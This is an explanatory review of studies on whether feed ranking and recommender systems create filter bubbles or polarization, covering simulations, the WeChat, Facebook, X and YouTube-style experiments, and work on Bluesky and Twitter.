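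The best way to check a simulation of social media users is to compare its results with those from real people, and some results have matched. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users who reacted to real posts from X. Adding posts from verified news sources increased engagement with news, as it had in a comparable experiment with people. This supports using simulated users to predict reactions to news posts, but it doesn't test whether they choose whom to follow the way people do.

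### Adding a recommender to a changing network

Sasahara and colleagues also tested what happens when a platform helps users replace the accounts they drop. In one version, the new account had recently posted something the user agreed with, as a recommender might suggest. The network ended up with about as many groups as before, and about as diverse, but it got there more than twice as fast. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a random replacement takes two tries on average and a well-chosen one takes a single try.

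In another version, users followed the original authors of posts that others had reposted. This doubled the number of closed triangles compared with random replacement, so people were more likely to get the same opinion through several connections. It also gave a few users very large followings. Sharing alone can produce some of the concentration that people blame on algorithms.

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, extended this model to 500 users who also see ten recommended posts at each step. When users drop an account, they replace it with whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with. The team compared three recommenders. One picked posts at random, another picked recent posts by people who share many of the user's contacts, and the third picked the posts closest to the user's opinion.

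Under all three, users eventually either agreed or split into separate groups. The recommender mainly affected how they reached that outcome. When unfollowing and social influence were about equally strong, recommending similar opinions tended to split the network before opinions had moved far apart, so users were among like-minded people earlier. But in runs that ended in agreement, the same recommender tended to prevent the temporary polarization that often came before agreement.

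Reposting had a larger effect on the outcome. Among the runs in which the network separated first, almost all ended in agreement when users didn't repost, but many ended in division when they did. Reposting also led to 34% more unfollowing in these runs, partly because users may unfollow a friend they agree with for reposting something they can't tolerate. In this model, reposting can therefore determine whether users end up divided, whichever recommender they have.

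### Recommending posts and recommending people

Both non-random recommenders that Zhao and colleagues tested suggest posts to read as well as accounts to follow, so the simulation can't separate the effects of the two kinds of suggestion. Those effects could differ a lot in real life. A recommended post appears once, but accepting a suggestion to follow an account that posts five times a day brings 150 posts over the next 30 days. The account's posts will keep coming even if the user switches to a chronological feed.

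*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) tested recommending people and recommending content separately. The simulated users were language models that read a post and reported whether it had changed their opinion. To recommend people, the researchers added links between users before the simulation began and assumed that everyone accepted them. To recommend content, they left the links unchanged and showed each post to some extra readers. Both tests used the same two matching methods, one based on shared contacts and the other on both shared contacts and similar opinions.

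Both kinds of recommendation generally produced more varied and more extreme opinions across the population than no recommendation. The largest difference was 0.12, on measures that run from 0 to 1. Recommendation therefore raised the level of polarization in this simulation, rather than only speeding it up. However, both kinds also gave users more posts to react to, so some of the increase may come from the extra reading, regardless of how the posts were chosen. Adding the same number of random links or readers would show how much. Users in this simulation also couldn't unfollow or repost, the habits that separated people in the other models.

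Evidence from Twitter suggests that recommending accounts to follow doesn't always narrow a person's network. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which accounts that followed "Who To Follow" suggestions ended up in denser but less politically uniform networks than accounts that found people through social endorsement. The suggestions may still have been quite one-sided, though less so than the choices people made through friends.

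### Friends against an algorithm on WeChat

In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) report a field experiment that directly compares articles chosen by an algorithm with articles endorsed by friends. They worked with the Chinese platform WeChat to randomly divide 2,141,267 users of its article feed into three groups for two weeks in January 2022. One group got articles chosen by an algorithm that WeChat had trained to increase clicks, likes and repeat visits. The other two got articles that their contacts had endorsed, newest first, but only one of these groups could see which contacts had endorsed an article.

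WeChat labels each article with one of 60 topics. Huang and colleagues counted an article as novel to a user if the user had not opened anything on its topic in the previous month.

Articles shown to users were about 1.3% more likely to be novel with peer sharing, whether anonymous or named, than with the algorithm. But the articles that users opened were 2.8% more likely to be novel with the algorithm than with anonymous peer sharing. Showing contacts' names also made opened articles more likely to be novel, but only by 0.7%.

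These results are compatible because people usually skip unfamiliar topics. Across the experiment, the odds of opening a novel article were about half those of opening a familiar one. Suppose friends share 50 novel and 50 familiar articles, and the user opens 5% of the novel ones and 10% of the familiar ones. A third of the user's reading is then novel. If an algorithm instead shows 48 novel and 52 familiar articles, but picks the novel ones well enough that the user opens 6% of them, the novel share rises to about 36%.

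Huang and colleagues say their findings challenge the idea that algorithms inherently create filter bubbles. The findings do show that a recommender trained largely on engagement can lead people to read about more new topics than their friends' sharing does. This counts against the broadest reading of "inherently", although peer sharing is only one possible baseline.

The effects are small, however, and novelty here has little to do with viewpoint. An article counts as novel if its topic is new, even if it repeats the reader's politics, and an opposing article on a familiar topic doesn't count. The average user had opened only 12.5 articles in the previous month, so many "novel" topics may have been old interests that users hadn't read about then. Two weeks is also too short to show the effects of repeated retraining.

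The experiment probably understates the differences between friends and the algorithm. When a user had read everything their contacts had shared, WeChat filled the feed with the algorithm's choices, so the peer groups received some of those too. The team repeated the analysis for users who were likely to have enough shared articles and got similar results.

### Bluesky and Mastodon

The social network Bluesky shows posts from followed accounts in time order by default, and users can add other feeds, many of them made by other users. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) examined 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from the platform's early months in 2023. In 62.3% of cases, the user already followed the post's author. In another 12.2%, someone the user followed had shared the post first. About three quarters of these interactions were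 therefore with posts that could have reached users through accounts they followed.

Most of the remaining interactions were with nearby accounts in the follow network. At least 80.6% of all interactions were with accounts that the user followed or that were followed by someone the user followed. In a random network where each user had roughly their real number of followers and followed accounts, the figure would be 22.4%. People were less likely to follow a more distant account after interacting with it. Within 30 days, 3.3% did so, compared with 11.9% for accounts one step beyond those they followed.

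A Bluesky user's attention can therefore be quite local without a learned ranking. But the default feed is a design choice that affects this result, because people can't like posts they never see. Failla and colleagues also measured distance in the network, which doesn't show whether nearby accounts share the user's opinions, since a user might follow accounts from both parties.

In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' positions on ten political topics, based on activity from December 2024 to May 2025. The model classified 82% of users as opposed to the Trump administration, 17% as neutral and 1% as supportive. Support for Russia in its war with Ukraine was equally rare. Salloum and colleagues describe the opposing sides on such topics as strongly isolated from each other.

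Their own figures make this less clear for the Trump administration. One index, which compares how densely users repost within and between the sides, was 0.74 out of 1. Another, which measures how much more supporters reposted each other than they would by chance, was only 0.07. Such a gap can arise when one side is tiny. If 10 supporters among 1,000 users each repost one other supporter and nine people from the majority, links among supporters are about 12 times as dense as links from supporters to everyone else, even though nine tenths of what they repost comes from outside their group.

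Labelling errors could also produce this pattern. The language model often mislabelled sarcasm, and on a platform where 82% of users oppose Trump, a few sarcastic opponents could make up much of the 1% it labelled as supporters. The evidence that Bluesky's users lean heavily one way is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its small minorities keep to themselves.

In *Bluesky*, an earlier study of five million users, Quelle and Bovet (2024) found no evidence of polarization in the political leaning of the news sources users shared. People with different views might have been reading the same news, or one political side might have been largely missing.

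Mastodon would be a cleaner test because, according to *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024), it shows posts in time order and has no recommendation algorithm. But that study examined the structure of newcomers' personal networks rather than their opinions.

Salloum and colleagues suggest that people may now be sorting themselves between platforms, making each platform more uniform. Many users left X after the American election of November 2024, and Bluesky grew quickly around that time. Leaving a platform is like unfollowing everyone on it at once, so it can separate people who would never have unfollowed each other individually. X's learned ranking may still have contributed, if the posts it promoted helped to drive those users away. In that case, it could have made Bluesky more one-sided, even though Bluesky doesn't rank posts by default.

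## Experiments that switch feed ranking on or off

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by randomly assigning users of one platform to a ranked or a chronological feed. The two groups then start out alike, so any later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the feeds. Comparing Bluesky's users with X's can't isolate this effect, because Bluesky's users chose a platform that doesn't rank posts by default.

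### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment around the 2020 American election. It was part of a collaboration with Meta in which the academics had the final say over what they published. From 24 September to 23 December, randomly chosen consenting users got chronological feeds on Facebook or Instagram, while a control group kept the usual ranking.

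The participants were heavy users. The control group spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average American monthly user, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. People with chronological feeds spent 37% more time than that average user, which was about a fifth less than the control group.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw.

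| Content | Average share of Facebook feed | Relative change when chronological | Average share of Instagram feed | Relative change when chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Compared with the chronological feed, Facebook's ranking showed people less politics and fewer untrustworthy sources, but more incivility. Switching to the chronological feed increased untrustworthy content by 68.8%, which would take it from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.

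Facebook's ranking increased the share of posts from sources on both the user's own side and the other side, as Messing notes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. The share from moderate and politically mixed sources fell, a pattern that doesn't fit a simple filter bubble. These figures cover everything people posted, including family news and pictures. For political content alone, Guess and colleagues found that ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources.

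After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the collaboration, said they didn't know why. The experiment may have been too short, the platforms may already have had their effect, or people may get enough information elsewhere.

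The experiments could also have missed small effects that add up over time. Messing cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argue that the data are too noisy to detect such effects. For example, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations every three months would be very hard to detect in one experiment, but if it continued for ten years, it would add up to 0.4 standard deviations.

### Emergency changes during the Facebook experiment

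The control group's ranking changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The original paper did not report these changes.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency changes from a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than at other times. That period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. They conclude that these changes may account for a considerable part of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds.

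A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes can't explain the whole difference between the feeds. In the experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's, which is the 68.8% rise in the table measured in the other direction. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for 51 days, then without them it would still have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's. If the cut lasted all 91 days, the figure would be about 22%.

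The calculation assumes that the changes did not affect the chronological feed. It also treats two definitions of "untrustworthy" as equivalent. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts by accounts with at least two reports against them.

In a reply, Guess and colleagues accepted that the control condition had changed. They said this could limit how far their results apply elsewhere but did not invalidate them. Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, quotes them as saying that their comparison was with "the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time".

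That defence is sound for the experiment itself, because both groups went through the same election and differed only in their feeds. But most readers wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary ranking. If Meta temporarily made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the null result for polarization is weak evidence about the feed people had used for years before.

Outsiders can't easily determine how much the changes mattered, because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could conceivably improve its ranking when it knows researchers are studying it, but they present no evidence that Meta made its changes for that reason.

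### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues only turned ranking off for people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also turned it on for people who had not been using it. They didn't need X's help, because X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you"), which adds posts from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological one ("Following").

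The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, participants reported which feed they used and answered questions about their politics. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In a second survey, about 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

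Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. Random assignment switched 580 of them to the ranked feed and kept 626 on the chronological one. The other 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, and about half of them were switched to the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching ranking on and one on switching it off.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
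|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |

The effects come from unrounded figures. The priorities in the second row are issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. All four effects of switching feed ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is.

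Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed the index by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. The switching-off experiment had three times as many participants, so it should have detected a move of 0.12 back towards the left. A simple lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

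Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. People can evidently change their minds about a prosecution or a war within weeks without feeling any differently about the parties. The Facebook study also found no effect on affective polarization. In an experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues did find one, but they moved hostile posts up or down within the ranked feed instead of replacing the feed.

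The effects on opinion seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. In total, 580 people switched feed ranking on, and some of these subgroups contain only a few hundred.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that a ranked feed shows users new accounts, and the ones they follow stay in their chronological feed after ranking is switched off.

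Suppose 10 of the 100 posts in someone's chronological feed come from conservative activists. The ranked feed raises this to 30, and the person follows several of the activists. Their chronological feed now contains 25 such posts. Switching ranking on added 20 posts, but switching it off removes only 5, so a researcher who observed only the second switch would conclude that ranking has little effect.

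The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Researchers recorded the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who gave permission. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched ranking on ended up following more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and more conservative activists (by 0.18). They did not follow significantly more or fewer liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

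A browser extension recorded what would have appeared in each participant's chronological feed. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had never switched. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension at that stage. The two groups' chronological feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment.

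This is good evidence that ranking lastingly changes people's feeds, but weaker evidence that the change explains their opinions. Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on for seven weeks and then off again. Such a test would show whether the new opinions last. Removing the newly followed accounts for some of those people would show whether the opinions last because of whom people follow.

The two groups also differed before the study began, because users had chosen their own starting feed. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. People who deliberately avoid a ranked feed may want more control over what they read, and may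 react differently to losing it.

People whose ranking was switched on may not have been seeing it for the first time. X showed new users the ranked feed by default, so many people on the chronological feed had presumably seen the ranked one before rejecting it. If that earlier exposure had influenced them, the experiment could understate the effect on a newcomer. It could also overstate the effect if people who had avoided the ranked feed found its content more novel than others would.

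Experiments in which people leave a platform offer a further check, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook for several weeks reduced political polarization. That result fits their explanation, but *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that the study counted seeing news from one's own side as part of polarization, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant without that component.

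### A shared tilt or separate bubbles?

A filter bubble in Pariser's sense would show liberals more liberal content and conservatives more conservative content, so a conservative shift in opinion is not in itself a sign of one. The extension recorded the first 100 posts that each participant would have seen in both feeds, and these records can be used to check whether X tailored content in this way.

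| Participants | Conservative share of political posts, chronological | Conservative share, ranked | Entropy, chronological (bits) | Entropy, ranked (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The conservative share rose for both groups. This made political content more varied for Democrats, because their chronological feeds were overwhelmingly liberal, but barely changed the variety for Republicans and independents, who already had an almost even mix. The difference between the groups shrank from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points.

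This pattern is a *common tilt*, a shift of everyone's feed in the same political direction. It is closer to homogenisation than to personal narrowing. It may still do harm, because a platform that moves millions of feeds the same way could influence an election more than one that moves half of them left and half right. But measures of personalised bubbles would not detect a common tilt, and giving everyone more varied posts would not necessarily remove it.

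X's ranking also did some sorting by party. It promoted political activists to everyone, but in both groups it gave a stronger boost to activists from the user's own side. The same feed can therefore have an overall tilt in political posts that is shared by all users, and something more like a filter bubble in one category of those posts.

Ranking could have caused more sorting than the averages show. The table combines Republicans and independents in one row, so ranking might have made Republicans' feeds more one-sided while making independents' feeds more mixed. The averages also don't show how many users saw a narrower range.

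The largest change in political information was the drop in posts by news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds but only 11.3% of the ranked ones. The share fell for both liberal and conservative outlets, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. A user could therefore see a slightly better balance of opinion in the ranked feed but much less reporting.

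The reason the feed tilted to the right is unclear. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that X promoted whatever attracted reactions, which in America in 2023 happened to be conservative content. Posts in the ranked feed did average 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. But deliberately favouring popular conservative accounts would produce the same pattern. Gauthier and colleagues compared complete feeds, so they can't distinguish between these explanations, and they note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

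### Twitter's tilt before Musk

The tilt to the right predates Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it randomly kept some users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups, using tweets by elected politicians in seven countries. The control group contained 11.6 million accounts that had never received recommended tweets, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. The other group was a sample of 46.5 million accounts with ranked feeds.

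The team measured an *amplification ratio*, which compares how likely people are to see a set of tweets in each kind of feed. As a percentage, it is

amplification = (chance of seeing them in a ranked feed / chance in a chronological feed − 1) × 100%

Ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. The team found no evidence that ranking amplified the far left and far right more than moderate parties.

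This agrees with the later result on X, which makes it less likely that Musk's preferences alone caused the tilt. Twitter staff did most of the research, with access to data that no outsider could have collected. The result was unflattering to the company, so its involvement is less of a worry than if the study had found no tilt.

However, an amplification ratio calculated across all users can't distinguish a tilt shared by everyone's feeds from a filter bubble. Suppose a platform has 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing users, and a right-wing politician posts on it.

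| Feed | Left-wing users who see the post | Right-wing users who see it | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 100 | 300 | |
| Ranking that promotes it to everyone | 150 | 450 | 50% |
| Ranking that promotes it only to supporters | 50 | 550 | 50% |

Both rankings amplify the post by 50%. Left-wing users see more of the politician under the first ranking but less under the second, which widens the difference between what the two sides see. Researchers have to calculate amplification separately for each side's users to tell which has happened, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with the content of feeds.

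The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of the order of posts, because ranked feeds add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which measured amplification on X with automated accounts, notes this limitation in its own results. It adds that when one account uses both feeds, activity in one may influence what the other shows. Twitter's experiment largely avoided the second problem because each account stayed in one group.

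### What each kind of experiment can measure

Experiments that switch ranking off measure how losing it affects current users, who have already built up habits and followed accounts. That is the right effect to measure for some decisions. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and these experiments estimate what established users can expect if they choose it.

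Switching ranking off can't show whether ranking helped shape those users' attitudes in the first place. The null result on Facebook is compatible with ranking never having affected attitudes, and also with ranking having had a large effect years earlier. The experiment on X makes the second possibility more credible but doesn't establish it for Facebook, where nobody has published a matching test of switching ranking on. The two platforms' ranking systems also promoted different material, since Facebook's reduced political content and X's increased it.

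Twitter's control group comes close to the long-term test on new users proposed earlier. When the company introduced ranking, it withheld it from some users and continued to do so, which gave the two groups years to diverge. But Huszár and colleagues measured the groups' exposure to politicians and news, not users' opinions.

Even such a test would miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes, such as the change Clementson describes in what people post. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Facebook experiment.

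Simulation is one way to study a change applied to every user. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, using retweets of politicians and news outlets. One part of the model determines which tweets reach a user's screen, based on how often each account posts and what similar users have retweeted. The other determines whether the user retweets them, based on the user's past behaviour. The two parts have six adjustable numbers in total, which the researchers fitted separately for each month.

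They then moved all simulated users to a chronological feed. In every month, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the accounts' audiences overlapped more across groups. Retweeting fell modestly. For comparison, the team simulated warnings about manipulation techniques and reminders to think about accuracy, which change how people react. These left the separation between audiences essentially unchanged.

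The result shows how an experiment on individual attitudes could find no effect even when the structure of a debate changes. But the model assumes that ranking shows people what similar users have shared, so removing ranking was always likely to mix audiences. The model also matched the real month-to-month changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.86 for the amount of retweeting.

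The simulation also leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which seems to have mattered most on X. Simulated users can retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before. If much of ranking's lasting influence comes from introducing people to accounts they go on to follow, the model can't measure how much of that influence would remain after a platform switched everyone to a chronological feed.

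## Whether narrower exposure changes opinions

Critics of filter bubbles usually claim both that recommender systems narrow what people see and that narrower feeds make people more extreme or more hostile to their opponents. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. People may scroll past posts they agree with or learn nothing new from them, and contact with opponents may push people further apart instead of bringing them closer.

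Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, compare two families of models that differ in how contact with others changes people's opinions. In *reinforcement models*, people exchange arguments, so like-minded people make each other more extreme, as in Sunstein's account of group polarization, while opponents moderate each other. In *rejection models*, people move towards views close to their own and away from views they find very distant.

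Suppose a person's opinion is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a simple reinforcement model, the person might know eight arguments for a policy and two against, since (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A like-minded user would add two arguments in favour, and an opponent would add two against. In a simple rejection model, the person would move halfway towards a like-minded user whose opinion is 0.4, but would move 0.1 away from an opponent whose opinion is −0.6.

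| The person hears from | Reinforcement | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| A like-minded user | 0.6 to 0.67 | 0.6 to 0.5 |
| An opponent | 0.6 to 0.33 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

A filter bubble increases contact with like-minded users and reduces contact with opponents, so it polarizes people in the first model and tends to moderate them in the second. In a rejection model, a like-minded user with a stronger opinion could still make someone more extreme, but the most extreme users meet only less extreme people, who gradually moderate them. In the model by Sasahara and colleagues described earlier, distant views have no effect, so contact with opponents neither moderates people nor pushes them further away.

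Keijzer and Mäs conclude that the evidence doesn't settle which model fits people online. They cite one field experiment in which people who saw strongly opposing content became more extreme, and another in which people who saw opposing content felt less hostile. Knowing how narrow a feed is therefore isn't enough to predict its effect on opinions. To measure that effect, researchers have to change what people see and then ask them what they think.

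### Less like-minded content on Facebook

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, did this in the same collaboration with Meta, and on the same dates, as the chronological-feed experiment. They first measured how one-sided American users' feeds were in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of theirs from like-minded sources.

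In a three-month experiment, 23,377 consenting users either kept their usual feed or got one that ranked all content from like-minded sources lower.

| Source of content | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change cut the share of content from like-minded sources by about a third, but most of what replaced it came from neutral sources. People with the altered feed also saw slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. They reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

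After the election, Nyhan and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no significant differences. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The largest, 0.056, was for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, in the direction of slightly more partisanship with the altered feed.

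Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight attitude measures. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. So any effect the altered feed had on the average user was small.

The change in political content was also small. The average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. Political content made up only about 7% of the median user's feed. If it made up the same share of the removed posts, participants lost three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately reduced all like-minded content, because a friend's holiday pictures can also signal political identity. But anyone who thinks partisan news causes the harm could reasonably object that the experiment removed little of it.

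The team also classified sources by their political leaning and did not measure the slant of individual posts. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content. Increasing it might have a larger effect, much as turning X's ranking on changed opinions while turning it off did not.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across three experiments, they recruited 7,851 Americans and analyzed data from 6,044 of them. The first experiment was about gun control and the other two about the minimum wage.

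Participants answered questions about the issue and about a week later watched a first video on the site. Liberals and conservatives got one that matched their views, while moderates got one from either side at random. Everyone then chose up to four more videos, each from a list of four recommendations. The *balanced* system offered two videos from each side. The *slanted* system offered three from the same side as the last video watched and one from the other.

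People with slanted recommendations watched more from the side they started on. The difference was about 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Someone choosing at random would also have shown a difference of about 12 points:

| Video chosen | Chance it is from the first video's side, slanted | Chance, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 75% | 50% |
| Third | 62.5% | 50% |
| Fourth | 56% | 50% |
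| Fifth | 53% | 50% |
| Average | 62% | 50% |

The chance falls because the recommendations slant toward the side of the last video watched, so choosing one video from the other side reverses the slant. Whichever system they had, liberals and conservatives also picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random choice would predict. Both the recommendations and people's own preferences therefore affected what they watched.

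Opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers about each issue into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The slanted system had no significant effect on most groups. The only exceptions were in the third experiment, where it moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. The system also had no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

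One reason may be that participants watched a similar mix of videos under both systems. A difference of 12 percentage points over four chosen videos is only about half a video per person. The experiment therefore tests the effect of slanted recommendations on opinions in one sitting better than it tests the effect of watching mostly one-sided videos.

Moderates provide a sharper contrast, because some started with a liberal video and others with a conservative one. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video later watched far fewer liberal videos and ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal video. With balanced recommendations, the two groups' opinions did not differ detectably. This looks like a small filter-bubble effect, in which similar people end up with different opinions because a system keeps them on the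 side where they happened to start, but a significant difference with slanted recommendations and a nonsignificant one with balanced recommendations don't establish that the type of recommendation mattered.

In a fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became more extreme, while others stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, though moderates again moved towards whichever side they watched.

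Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in experiments on persuasion. They say their results can't rule out effects of months or years of use, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Unlike YouTube, the site did not adapt its recommendations to anyone's longer viewing history.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who say algorithms cause polarization. That seems right for the claim that YouTube quickly radicalizes ordinary viewers, but less convincing for claims about slow change, which these experiments could not have detected.

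### Following the other side's news

For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy changed only which news outlets people followed on Facebook. He found that news from the other political side reduced hostility towards the opposing party but had no detectable effect on political opinions.

In slides on the study, Levy reports that 37,494 people recruited through Facebook advertisements took the first survey in February and March 2018. Levy randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, up to four conservative outlets, or none. Of the people offered outlets that shared their politics, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets that opposed their politics. About two months later, 17,635 people took a second survey.

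Levy measured affective polarization partly by the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a warmth scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered agreeing ones. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.96 degrees. An earlier experiment found that a month away from Facebook reduced the gap by 2.09 degrees.

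The effects were small, but they came from a single offer, after which people used Facebook as they liked. They fit reinforcement models better than rejection models, at least for feelings about parties. However, Levy compared the two offers with each other rather than with the control group, partly because people in the control group were more likely to answer the second survey. So the result doesn't show whether opposing news reduced hostility, agreeing news increased it, or both.

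Levy's results don't necessarily conflict with those of Nyhan and colleagues. Levy added partisan news outlets to people's feeds, whereas Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts of all kinds, and mostly neutral sources took their place. Partisan news may affect how people feel about the parties even if most like-minded content doesn't.

Facebook's ranking weakened Levy's intervention by showing people fewer posts from the outlets they had subscribed to when those outlets opposed their views. For example, liberals who subscribed to Fox News saw fewer of its posts than liberals who subscribed to MSNBC saw of MSNBC's, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The ranking may have been responding to what these users had clicked on before.

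Levy concludes that Facebook's algorithm may increase polarization, but the size of the effect depends on the feed used for comparison. In the control group, opposing outlets supplied 17% of the posts from outlets on either side. Levy estimates that each additional percentage point reduces the gap in warmth by 0.12 degrees. Raising the share to 50% would therefore reduce the gap by about 4 degrees, close to the low end of estimates for how much it grew in the United States between 1996 and 2016. But opposing outlets made up only 19% of people's visits to news sites in general, and raising Facebook's share to match would reduce the gap by just 0.24 degrees.

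### Five ways of choosing three posts

In a newer experiment, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) built a miniature social media platform to compare ways of selecting posts. They found effects on people's opinions after only a few posts.

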